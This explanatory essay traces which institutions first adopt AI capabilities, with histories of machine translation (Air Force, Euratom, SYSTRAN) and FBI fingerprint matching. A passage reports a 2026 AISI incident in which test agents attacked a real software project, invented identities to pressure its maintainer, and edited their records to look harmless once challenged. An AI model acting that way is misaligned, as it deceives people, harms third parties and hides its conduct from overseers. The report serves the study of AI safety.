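# Which institutions adopt new AI capabilities first, and why it matters for safety

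## What adopting first means, and how to test who does it

Some institutions adopt new artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities well before others. One organisation may use a translation program or a face-matching system in its regular work years before others do. Many people suppose that security agencies (intelligence services, armed forces, police forces and border forces) usually adopt first. In *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs?*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, one participant described meeting people outside the AI field who think the US government probably has secret models more powerful than those of the leading AI companies. Someone replied that the American military had a large lead in high technology around 1960 or 1970 but lost it long ago.

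Which institutions adopt first matters for safety because early users encounter a technology's failures before anyone else does. Some of them may not disclose those failures, so later users may run into the same ones without warning. If a bank adopts a faulty system, its customers complain and journalists hear about it, but the law may forbid an intelligence service's staff to mention that such a system exists. Companies can be just as quiet. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a product on the market leads to user reports, outside research and press coverage, while a system that only the developer's own staff use gives outsiders none of these signals.

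Governments are making decisions that depend on which institutions adopt first. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that aims to give its three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models. The Secretary of War writes in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers and users intend. The danger of accepting imperfect alignment depends a good deal on how early the department adopts a model relative to other users. An armed force that goes first has to find many faults itself that would already be known if millions of other people had used the model before it.

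### Four different firsts

When people say that an institution "had a technology first", they may mean that it paid for the research, or that it was the first to put the technology into operational use, to use it in large volume, or to see it fail. Operational use means routine use in an institution's real work, as distinct from funding, a demonstration or a trial.

Different institutions can be first in different senses, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 1990 a navy pays a university to work out how to identify a ship from the sound of its engine. The researchers succeed and demonstrate the method to some admirals, but the navy does nothing further. In 1996 a harbour authority buys a version of the software and uses it every night to log arrivals and charge fees. In 1998 a ferry operator receives a bill for an oil tanker's berth and becomes the first person to catch an error.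 In 2003 an insurer starts running the software on recordings from four hundred ports. The navy was the first to fund the capability, but the harbour authority was the first to put it to use. The ferry operator never used the software, and a wrong output often affects someone other than the person running the system.

Funding and use are the pair most easily confused in practice. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, a speech he gave as US national security adviser, Sullivan (2024) recalled that many of the technological leaps of the previous 80 years came out of public research, funding and procurement. He also said that the Defense Department and other agencies funded a large share of AI work in the twentieth century. This is good evidence of who sponsored AI, but not of who first relied on the results day to day. Even a purchased system can end up unused, as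 in the navy's project.

Volume of use should be measured separately because rare faults usually appear only under heavy use. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 cases, an office that handles 50 cases a day will take about five and a half years, on average, to encounter it, while a company that handles a million a day will encounter it about ten times a day. The first operational user may therefore work with a system for years without finding defects that a heavier user discovers within a week.

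### Diffusion and the adoption lag

Economists call the spread of a technology from early to late users diffusion. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, describe the usual path: users with more technical skill or more appetite for risk go first, mainstream users follow once the technology has proved its worth, and the cautious come in when it has become standard. Plotted over time, the share of potential users who have adopted tends to trace an S. Zvi Griliches fitted such a curve in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest, and its usual form is

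Y(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

where Y(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, δ₁ is the share who adopt in the end, δ₃ sets the speed, and δ₂ slides the whole curve earlier or later on the calendar. Adoption runs fastest when half of the eventual users have joined, at t = −δ₂/δ₃. The search for a first adopter concerns the far left of this curve, where it is almost flat and a handful of users hardly register in the statistics.

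Another limitation of the S-curve is that it counts adopters, so an organisation that uses a technology once a month has the same weight as one that uses it all day. Economists therefore measure intensity of use separately. Fink and colleagues give the example of Vietnam, which in 1994 had as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1980. That is a 14-year gap in intensity, regardless of when the first computer arrived in Vietnam. First operational use differs from first use in large volume in the same way.

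Studies of countries usually measure adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. Fink and colleagues estimate 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. They also find that the lag has shrunk from about 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to about 15 years for those since 2000.

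These figures come from national totals, so they cannot show whether the army or the post office moved first within a country. Comparing institutions requires a different starting point, the first operational use anywhere. The adoption lag for a kind of institution is the number of years from that first use until an institution of that kind begins operational use. In the invented example, harbour authorities have a lag of zero and insurers a lag of seven years. The lag for navies is not yet defined because no navy has used the software. If one began in 2001, the lag would be five years, and the money spent in 1990 would not shorten it.

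As adoption lags shrink, it also becomes harder to tell who adopted first. A rough date is enough when decades separate early from late users, but when the gap is a few months, as it may be with recent AI models, the order can depend on exactly what counts as routine use.

### Three rival hypotheses

Recent statements by American defence officials suggest that security agencies are not the first to adopt new AI capabilities, although Sullivan's history of sponsorship and various theories about why institutions adopt early lend some plausibility to the common belief that they are. The Department of War directs its technology office to arrange for the latest models to reach its forces "within 30 days of public release", so it expects to get them up to a month after the public does. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an analysis by Annett and Giordano from the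 US National Defense University, reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief of research and engineering, has emphasised that it historically under-deployed AI. Neither statement is conclusive. Officials who want faster adoption have a reason to describe their own department as slow, and the department's strategy also has classified annexes covering special initiatives.

A second view is that commercial and civil users adopt first. These include companies, hospitals, private individuals, and the parts of the state with no security task, such as a post office or an office that issues driving licences. Sullivan's speech gives this view some support. He said that private companies, not the government, were leading the development of AI, and he urged national security agencies to start using the most advanced systems right after they were developed, as he said many in private industry were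 doing. He was speaking for the government when he described business as quicker, but he too was arguing for speed.

The remaining possibility is that developers themselves lead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how AI companies use their own systems, opens by predicting that the most advanced future systems "will first be deployed inside the frontier AI companies developing them". In a loose sense this is true of any technology, because whoever builds a machine can switch it on before anyone else. Kwon and Casper's definition makes the hypothesis more specific. They count a system as internally deployed if it is available only within the organisation that developed it and already performs tasks and generates value there, rather than still being under development. A model that writes code its developer depends on is therefore in operational use, unlike one that is only being tested.

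A police force or intelligence service that builds a tool for its own work could be classed as either a developer or a security agency. It counts here as a security agency, because the common belief predicts that such an agency would adopt first.

### The test

Anyone can get the answer they want about who adopts first by choosing the right cases. Security agencies will certainly come first in missile guidance and breaking foreign ciphers, because hardly anyone else has a use for them. Banks will come first in detecting card fraud. So before looking at the history, we should specify what would have to be true for the common belief to hold.

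Security agencies systematically lead if they are the first to put new capabilities into operational use, by a clear margin, in most cases, and if the pattern also holds for capabilities that nobody picked for their usefulness to spies or soldiers. A grant, a prototype or a successful trial does not count as operational use. A margin is clear if it is wider than the uncertainty in the dates. If a police force and a telephone company began within a few months of each other and the records are patchy, the case is a tie. "Most" means more than half, so one or two famous examples are not enough.

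The condition about selection is the hardest to satisfy. Machine translation, fingerprint matching, speech recognition, face recognition, computer vision and the large language models of 2022 to 2026 all have reasonably long or well-documented histories, but these six capabilities are not a random sample. Fingerprint matching is police work almost by definition, so early adoption by the police would tell us little about how they adopt technology in general. Computer vision and language models are much better tests, because factories, shops and schools have as much use for them as armies do.

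The rival hypotheses have to meet the same standard. There may also be no kind of institution that consistently adopts first, and the order may depend on the capability or the decade. Any conclusion applies only to the public record, because an institution could have used a capability earlier in secret.

### Error, misuse and alignment failure

What early users see when a system fails depends on the kind of failure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways AI can do harm partly by who, if anyone, intends the harm.

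In a plain error, the system gets something wrong and nobody knows it. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that in October 2017 Israeli police relied on an automatic translation of a Palestinian worker's post, took "Good morning" to mean "Hurt them", and arrested him.

Misuse is something a person does. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure, against its developer's wishes. Another example would be a police officer who ran a former partner's photograph through a face-matching system. The system may work perfectly in both cases.

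An alignment failure occurs when a capable system pursues something that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues define it slightly differently, as a system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a criterion that is easier to apply. The goal is at fault if the system was able to do what its makers wanted but its behaviour fits some other goal, and the failure is one of capability if the system was not able. The 2017 translation was a capability failure, because the software was only translating and did it badly.

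A much clearer alignment failure occurred in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff gave AI agents (systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own) a cybersecurity challenge and access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Three facts complicate the case. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, and AISI could not establish to what extent the agent believed the situation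 was fictional. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside its limits, which meets the criterion.

The boundaries between these categories are loose, as Shah and colleagues say. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself.

Most of the recorded failures of translation, fingerprint, speech and face systems are plain errors. Each system did one narrow task and had little scope to pursue anything else, so their history is poor evidence about misaligned goals. It is much better evidence about detection (whether someone notices a failure) and disclosure (whether people outside the institution learn of it). An agency that kept quiet about a mistranslation would have similar reasons to keep quiet about a misbehaving AI agent.

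Even there, the older record probably makes the institutions look better than they are. A mistranslation stays on the page, where anyone who reads the language can find it. But when someone publicly challenged the agent in the AISI incident over its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI's security team noticed three days after the behaviour began, and only because unusual traffic was leaving one of its machines.

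## Machine translation: the Air Force, the European Commission and the web

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one language into another. IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration on 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences, spelled in Roman letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The program had six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings, according to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that computers might be translating several languages in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

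Dostert had argued that only a demonstration would attract research money, and he was right. According to *Language and Machines* (1966), a later review of the whole effort by the ALPAC committee, the Department of Defense spent $11.9 million on machine translation research over about ten years, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) $1.3 million. The armed forces and the CIA, which wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing, paid about two-thirds of the total, and the Air Force alone paid nearly half. The CIA also funded Georgetown through the National Science Foundation, providing $65,000 of a $100,000 grant in June 1956.

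### A dictionary on a glass disc

In 1955 the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, an intelligence unit in Ohio that studied foreign weapons and science, asked the service's research centre in Rome, New York, for a translation machine. *Machine Translation at NAIC* (Bostad, 1995) tells the story from inside the unit, which the Air Force later renamed the National Air Intelligence Center. IBM built the first version, the Mark I. *The Photoscopic Language Translator* (Macdonald, 1960) reports that it had been translating the newspaper *Pravda* since June 1959. But the machine was in IBM's laboratory and ran mostly under an Air Force research contract, so this was a trial rather than operational use.

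The designers' main difficulty was memory. Russian words change their endings so often that a full dictionary needs hundreds of thousands of entries, far more than an ordinary computer of the 1950s could search quickly. The designers stored the dictionary on a ten-inch glass disc with about 700 circular tracks of microscopic black and clear squares, which held 30 million bits. A typist copied the Russian text on to punched paper tape, where each letter became a six-digit binary code and each word one long binary number. The disc held its entries in numerical order. As it spun, a beam of light read part of a track, and the machine compared the entry there with the word on the tape, digit by digit. The first digit that differed showed whether to move the beam forwards or back.

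Once the beam had found the right track, the machine tried the longest entries first, so it matched "time constant" before "time". It then typed the English equivalent and went on to the next piece of Russian. If it found no match, it spelled the word out in Roman letters and printed it in red, which showed the dictionary's compilers what to add.

This method translates words and short phrases with hardly any regard for the sentence around them. ALPAC printed a sample of the Air Force's output from late 1964 or later, taken from the translation of a Russian article on space biology. The machine translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The Russian word for a cell also means a cage, and the word for tissue also means cloth. Serotonin, a chemical in the blood, came out as "gray-fineness", apparently because the machine had split a word missing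 from its dictionary into parts that were listed there. When it could not choose between two meanings, it often printed both, separated by a slash.

### Who was first

IBM's improved machine, the Mark II, went to the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in 1963, according to Bostad, or in 1964, according to Pedtke's *U.S. Government Support and Use of Machine Translation* (1997). ALPAC dates its full operation to February 1964. The Air Force may not have been the first operational user, because Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* says that Georgetown's rival system went into Euratom's nuclear research centre at Ispra, in Italy, in 1963 and into the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1964. Pigott's *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992* (1993) says the American commission had the system before Ispra did.

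These users started within a few months of each other and the sources disagree about the order, so the case is a tie. The Atomic Energy Commission is an awkward example of a civil user because it also made nuclear weapons, but Ispra was a civil laboratory. Its scientists were among the first to use machine translation, though the CIA had largely funded their system. The agency had put more than $1.5 million into Georgetown's work, counting funds that passed through the National Science Foundation.

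Military and civil institutions also began using computers for a simpler task, producing lists of technical terms, at nearly the same time. In 1965 the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim began using a computer to print such lists for its human translators. The European Coal and Steel Community, a civil body in Luxembourg, had already used a computer to produce a five-language glossary of steel terms for a congress in October 1964.

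The Air Force nevertheless used machine translation heavily. Between June and September 1964, its machine ran for about 13 hours a day and translated an average of 103,146 Russian words per working day.

### The ALPAC review

By then the sponsors were unsure what their funding had achieved. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, also acting for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

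The committee first found that the government was not short of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal office that sent work to specialists at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. ALPAC found no intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translation, and some witnesses said analysts would not have had time to read more translations.

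For costs, it relied largely on the consultancy Arthur D. Little's study of the Air Force unit. Machine translation there needed 43 staff, many of them editors who corrected the output.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Machine output, edited | $36 |
| Outside contractors | $33 |
| JPRS | $21.60 |
| Machine output, unedited | $7.63 |

The Air Force's edited machine translation cost about 1.7 times as much as human translation by JPRS. The Air Force's figure was $36 per 1,000 Russian words. JPRS charged $16 per 1,000 English words, which is equivalent to $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words because a Russian text grows by about 35% in English. In places, ALPAC compared the $36 and $16 directly, without this adjustment. The real gap was probably wider than 1.7 times, because the $36 left out overheads and the price of the equipment, while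 the JPRS charge included overheads. Hutchins summarises ALPAC as finding machine translation twice as expensive as human translation, but that is true only of the comparison with JPRS, and only loosely.

The machine did not save time either. An average document took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's system, mainly because it had to wait for editing and production, whereas JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days.

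To measure quality, John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, took passages from a Russian book in three human and three machine translations. He asked 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian to rate 144 sentences each for intelligibility, on a scale from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). The human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and the machine translations 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study. In a separate test with physics texts, readers of unedited Air Force output worked 21% more slowly than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing narrowed the gap in comprehension to 13%.

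ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended supporting linguistics as a science and developing tools to help human translators. According to Hutchins, the report virtually ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade.

Hutchins adds that many people at the time condemned the ALPAC report as biased and short-sighted. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown system, complained that the experts had set out to defend linguistics rather than machine translation. His complaint has some merit, since the committee proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics. But two of its members, Anthony Oettinger and David Hays, had worked on machine translation, and the committee's measurements of the Air Force's service look sound. The charge of short-sightedness is stronger, because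 ALPAC judged the technology mainly by one customer's need for Russian-to-English translation, at a time when translators were cheap and plentiful. It said much less about institutions that must publish everything in several languages.

### Readers who need only the gist

The Air Force engineer Shiner (1958) argued in *The USAF Automatic Language Translator, Mark I* that rough machine translation would be useful because engineers who keep up with foreign research spend much of their time deciding what to ignore. With a rough translation, a reader could discard 100 documents and pick out the one that deserved proper attention. A biologist who reads "cages of different fabrics" can still tell that the paper is about cell cultures, though a publisher could not sell a translation of that quality.

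ALPAC's report contains a formula that makes the difference precise. It gives the saving from using unedited machine output instead of a human translation:

S = H − M − W × N × (T − t)

Here S is the saving per 1,000 words, H and M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is what an hour of a reader's time costs, and N is the number of readers. T and t are the hours a reader needs for 1,000 words of machine output and of human translation. ALPAC took H as $21.60, M as $7.63 and W as $10. Machine text took twice as long to read, 0.16 hours against 0.08, so each reader lost 80 cents' worth of time:

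S = 13.97 − 0.80N

With one reader, machine translation saves $13.17 per 1,000 words. The saving disappears between the 17th and 18th reader, and at 175 readers, the usual number of copies at one agency, it becomes a loss of about $126. Poor text can therefore save money for one analyst but waste it for a publisher with many readers. The formula leaves out misunderstandings, which would add to the cost.

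The Air Force's analysts generally found the early unedited output unsatisfactory, so the translation unit added editors. Bostad recalls that in the 1960s and early 1970s these editors almost rewrote the text. The unit did not switch to light corrections, made in ink on the computer printout, until 1974, when it faced a large backlog and talk of closing the translation service.

In 1987, analysts began receiving completely unedited machine translations on their own terminals. They used them mostly for titles, tables of contents, captions and single paragraphs. A few years later, the collapse of East Germany gave Western intelligence services 180,000 pages of Soviet and East German documents, far more than the translators could handle. In 1992, staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which had no linguists to edit the results, began reading whole documents in raw machine translation, with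 a photocopy of each original page alongside. Analysts became more tolerant of unedited translations partly because the software improved and partly because the alternative was often no translation at all.

### SYSTRAN and the civil users

These later services ran on SYSTRAN, Toma's program. After ALPAC had cut off American funds, he finished it in Germany with support from the country's national research foundation. The Air Force installed it in 1969, according to Bostad and Pigott, or replaced the Mark II with it in 1970, according to Hutchins. A civil sponsor paid for part of the development and an armed force became the early operational user, the reverse of what happened with the Georgetown system.

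The European Commission signed a contract with Toma at the end of 1975 and began a pilot in February 1976. Six of the Commission's translators spent two months building dictionaries, then five went back to ordinary translation because they saw little future in the system. Pigott, the one who stayed, remembers the English phrase "on the other hand" coming out in French as *sur l'autre main*, which refers to an actual hand. Evaluations in 1978 and 1979 showed progress, but the system took more than ten more years to come into general use within the Commission. By May 1993 it was translating almost 1,500 texts a month, averaging six pages each.

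Canada's weather service moved faster with a much narrower task. From 1977 a system called METEO, developed at the University of Montreal, translated English weather bulletins into French. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, so they contain far fewer of the ambiguities that general systems had failed to resolve. The wider public got free translation in December 1997, when the search engine AltaVista put SYSTRAN on a web page called Babel Fish.

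Taking 1963 as the first operational use anywhere, the adoption lags are as follows.

| User | Operational use | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear research centres | 1963–64 | 0–1 years |
| US Air Force | 1963–64 | 0–1 years |
| Canadian weather service | 1977 | 14 years |
| European Commission, general use | about 1990 | about 27 years |
| Public, free on the web | 1997 | 34 years |

The Air Force did not lead by a clear margin, so the common belief about security agencies is not strictly true here. It was still decades ahead of most civil institutions, which may be what people mean when they say the military had translation first. Who was first also depends on what counts as machine translation. ALPAC reserved the term for useful text that no human had edited. By that standard, the Air Force's date moves from 1964 to 1987, when its analysts began receiving unedited translations, and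 Canada's weather bulletins, which needed comparatively little correction, have a good claim to be earlier.

### From the web to language models

Intelligence analysts got machine translation over a network slightly before the public did. Pedtke describes a SYSTRAN-based web translator running in 1997 on Intelink, a classified network that more than 100,000 people could access. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had its own system, CYBERTRANS, for getting the gist of a text quickly. The NSA supplied specialised dictionaries, but the main engine was also SYSTRAN. So at least in 1997, one of the most secretive users in the world relied largely on an engine that civil institutions could also obtain.

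Armed forces had a clearer lead in field translation. The US Army tested a portable system with a scanner in Haiti in 1995 and later sent a 30-pound successor to Bosnia, so that soldiers who didn't know the language could judge whether a captured document mattered. Ordinary travellers didn't get phone apps that could translate a sign through the camera until about 2010. Security agencies also have more reason than companies to pay for languages that few customers speak. Bosnia, for example, created a sudden American demand for Serbo-Croatian.

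The order of adoption has since changed for widely used languages. Neural systems learn from very large collections of translated text and take the whole sentence into account. If a sentence about biology contains the word "tissue", for example, they can use it to translate "cell" in the biological sense and not as a cage. Google put such a system into its free public translation service in 2016. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn to translate as a by-product of training on text in many languages. Google began using its Gemini models in the same service in December 2025.

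The staff of the companies that build the best general systems are now probably the first to use them. IBM's company history *Machine-aided translation* describes an early example. In 2008 IBM introduced a system called n.Fluent to translate its own employees' documents, web pages and messages, and it improved as they used it. The public and business customers usually come next. The US Department of War aims to receive new models within 30 days of their public release, which would put armed forces level with those customers or slightly behind them. A secret system could be better, but a translation model needs enormous amounts of text and computing power, and the large AI companies have plenty of both.

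### Who found the errors

The Air Force's system for detecting translation errors was thorough and entirely internal. The editors who corrected the translations found most of the errors. They collected missing words and ridiculous translations, and at one time six people did nothing but report faults in the Russian system to SYSTRAN's developers. The unit attached a questionnaire to every machine translation so that specialists could object to the terminology. It also ran each new version of the program on tens of thousands of random sentences before accepting it.

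Outsiders learned how bad the early output was because the sponsors commissioned a review and the National Academy of Sciences published it with samples. Nelson (1967) then reported the review's findings in *Science*. Publication was easier because the material was not very sensitive. At the agency that circulated 175 copies, about 90% of the translated documents came from open literature, so a critic could compare the machine translation with the printed Russian.

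Nobody without a clearance could make the same check on most of what analysts later translated on Intelink, which ran at the Secret and Top Secret levels. Pedtke reports that users there were enthusiastic but gives no error count. By contrast, the post that Israeli police misread in 2017 was on Facebook, where an Arabic speaker could check it.

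## Fingerprint matching: national police first

Although ALPAC found that the American government had plenty of translators, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was heading for a shortage of fingerprint clerks. Its Identification Division kept a national file of arrested people for police forces across the country. By the early 1960s the file covered about 15 million people, according to Moses, Higgins and colleagues in *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)*, and staff searched some 30,000 incoming cards against it every day. An employee could fully classify and search only 3.3 cards an hour, so each day's cards took more than 1,100 eight-hour shifts.

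The clerks used a version of a filing system that two police sub-inspectors in Bengal, Qazi Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, developed in the 1890s. Lara Ballard describes it in *Three Pillars of Identity Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. A clerk notes whether each of the ten fingers has a whorl, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups. If 15 million cards fell evenly into those groups, each would hold about 14,600. The FBI added finer subdivisions, but someone still had to compare the remaining cards by eye.

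### How a computer compares two prints

Fingerprint examiners look for minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. The FBI wanted a machine that would do the same, and called its prototype Finder. Banner, who ran the FBI section responsible for Finder, explains how it worked in *The State of Development of the FBI's Automatic Fingerprint Identification System*.

An operator loaded cards into trays, and a belt carried them to a scanner. A spot of light about a thousandth of an inch wide swept across each print, line by line. White paper reflected the light and black ink did not, so a detector could record the pattern of ridges. Special circuits then cleaned up the image by closing small breaks, separating blurred ridges and blanking out smudges. They located each ridge ending and fork and recorded its horizontal position X, vertical position Y and the angle θ of the ridge. All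 this took about half a second per finger.

People never press a finger on a card in exactly the same place twice. A program therefore estimated the centre of the print from the flow of its ridges and shifted and rotated all the points to a standard position. Another program sorted the print into a class, so the computer had to search only part of the file.

To compare two prints, the computer paired every point on one with every point on the other and calculated the differences:

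ΔX = X₁ − X₂, ΔY = Y₁ − Y₂, Δθ = θ₁ − θ₂

The program discarded pairs whose points were too far apart. If both prints come from the same finger, the correct pairs all have nearly the same differences. Suppose each print has three points, and the second print sits slightly to the left of the first. Of the nine possible pairs, the three correct ones show the same small shift, while the shifts of the other six are scattered. The program looked for such a cluster and scored denser clusters higher. This method tolerates some missing or false points, because a cluster can still be found without a few of its members.

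An ordinary large computer of the time took almost a tenth of a second to compare two prints, so checking one print against prints of the same finger from 15 million people would have taken about 17 days. The FBI therefore planned a special processor that could make each comparison in a thousandth of a second or less. It also planned to have a technician check every match by eye.

### From the FBI to city police

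In 1963 Carl Voelker, an FBI agent in the Identification Division, asked two engineers at the National Bureau of Standards, Raymond Moore and Joe Wegstein, for help. In December 1966 the FBI invited bids for a machine that could locate minutiae to within a tenth of a millimetre. It received 14 proposals and gave contracts to two companies in June 1967, while Wegstein developed the matching programs. One of the companies, Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, finished the prototype in August 1972. In 1974 the FBI ordered five production machines from Rockwell International, which delivered them in 1975 and 1976.

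Moses and colleagues report that the FBI spent the three years after delivery using the readers to convert its 15 million cards. It therefore could not search the whole file by computer until about 1979. Meanwhile, Rockwell sold a version called Printrak to local police, starting with a trial site in San Jose, California. Ratkovic (1980), in *Increasing Efficiency in the Criminal Justice System*, mentions that a colleague at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, visited a few working sites in about 1977. A city police force may well have been the first to match fingerprints routinely by computer, using technology that the FBI had paid for, but the dates are too close and too vague to be sure.

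Military research contributed little. Ratkovic and his colleagues had studied ways of matching whole images for the Department of Defense, and thought this would work better on fingerprints than matching minutiae. They took the idea to the FBI in about 1978, but the FBI was committed to minutiae and not interested.

Police in Britain, France and Japan had started similar projects in the 1960s. The FBI mainly wanted to find out whether an arrested person already had a record, using clean prints of all ten fingers. The other three wanted to identify the latent prints that criminals leave at crime scenes, which is much harder because these are often smudged fragments of one finger. The Paris police lost interest in the early 1970s when the staff responsible changed. Britain's Home Office was still doing research in 1974, and added a count of the ridges between neighbouring points to the usual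 measurements. Japan's National Police Agency turned to the electronics company NEC in 1969, and representatives of both visited the FBI that year to learn from its plans. NEC installed its system in 1982, and the Japanese police began searching for crime-scene prints within a year.

American local police also cared most about solving crimes. Reed (1981), in *Automated Fingerprint Identification*, reports that after Minnesota set up a computer network in 1979, identifications rose from 69 to 90 per 1,000 crime-scene prints, and the work needed for each identification fell from 35 hours to 10. In San Francisco, Ken Moses of the city's police persuaded his chief to ask for a system three years running, but the mayor vetoed it each time. Politicians then put the question to the voters, 80% of whom approved it in 1982. NEC beat two other suppliers in a test with 50 crime-scene prints from old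 cases, and completed the installation in December 1983. The city reported that identifications from crime-scene prints rose tenfold in 1984.

Other changes probably contributed to the increase. The department also created a round-the-clock crime-scene unit, required patrol officers to report every serious crime that might have left prints, and searched every print of adequate quality. Minnesota's 30% improvement is a rate per print, so it measures more directly what computer searching added. The San Francisco account also comes from Moses, who was the system's leading advocate.

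San Francisco's success led many other police forces to buy fingerprint-matching systems, and by 1999 there were 500 sites worldwide. The FBI fell behind the agencies that had imitated it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The FBI Fingerprint Identification Automation Program* (1991), a study for Congress, called the bureau's system obsolete and incompatible with the states' more advanced ones. An average FBI check took 15 to 20 working days. The FBI's replacement, the Integrated Automated Fingerprint Identification System (IAFIS), became fully operational only in July 1999.

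### Civil users and intelligence agencies

Civil uses of fingerprint matching first grew inside police systems. In 1989 California's justice department ran 362,188 civil searches, more than its 295,949 criminal ones. Civil searches like these typically screen people who apply for jobs or licences. About 4% of the department's civil searches found a match, compared with 18% of its criminal ones.

National identity schemes came later. India's Aadhaar programme, which began issuing identity numbers in 2010, has taken fingerprints and iris scans from more than a billion people, and searches for duplicates before issuing a number. Phones made fingerprint matching an everyday habit, especially after Apple put a sensor in the iPhone 5s in 2013, although a few earlier phones had one. A phone's task is much easier than a police search because the phone only has to compare a finger with a few stored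 prints.

The armed forces and intelligence agencies were also late. Ballard writes that the American military did not need to identify and monitor individuals, rather than states, until the counterterrorism campaign that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The term "identity intelligence" first appeared in US military doctrine in 2013. Ballard, a former intelligence oversight officer, was well placed to know, though an agency could have run a small secret system earlier.

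If the first routine matching began in about 1977, the approximate adoption lags are as follows.

| User | Operational use | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| American city police | about 1977 | 0 years |
| FBI | 1977–79 | 0–2 years |
| Japanese national police | 1983 | 6 years |
| Civil checks in California | by 1989 | 12 years at most |
| US armed forces and intelligence agencies | after 2001 | at least 24 years |
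| Indian identity scheme | 2010 | 33 years |
| iPhone owners | 2013 | 36 years |

Police therefore led civil users by a clear margin, but in a task that had been police work for decades. The FBI also hunts foreign spies, but the division that developed Finder kept records for ordinary policing. The case gives little support to the idea of a secret service with technology years ahead of everyone else, because the early users were domestic police forces, and San Francisco's force bought its system after a public vote.

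### Secret accuracy tests

The public could vote on a fingerprint system but rarely find out how accurate it was. The International Association for Identification, a professional body, published the results of the earliest competitive tests in 1986. Moses and colleagues report that some vendors then demanded that police keep test results secret, and the police generally agreed. Police staff often became loyal to their supplier and kept quiet about how the systems performed in daily use. As a result, researchers and potential buyers found it very hard to compare products.

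The accuracy figures that did circulate came largely from contracts and acceptance tests. They suggested that when a person is on file, a search with ten clean prints almost always finds them, but a search with a crime-scene print misses them about a quarter of the time. Misses are hard to detect because an empty result looks the same whether the software has failed or the person has never been fingerprinted.

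Examiners learned about the systems' weaknesses through use. According to *Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems*, a chapter in a 2009 National Academies report on forensic science, experienced examiners marked the same print differently for different vendors' software. They sometimes left out points they could see clearly, because including them made the search worse.

### The Mayfield case

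On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of the prints abroad for help. On 19 March the FBI identified one as belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later investigated the case and published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

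An FBI examiner had marked seven points on the print and searched for it in IAFIS, which returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield. Ouhnane Daoud, the Algerian who had left the print, was not in the database, but Mayfield's fingerprint looked remarkably similar to his. In the chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the inspector general's office found that as many as ten points on the print were broadly consistent with both men's fingers.

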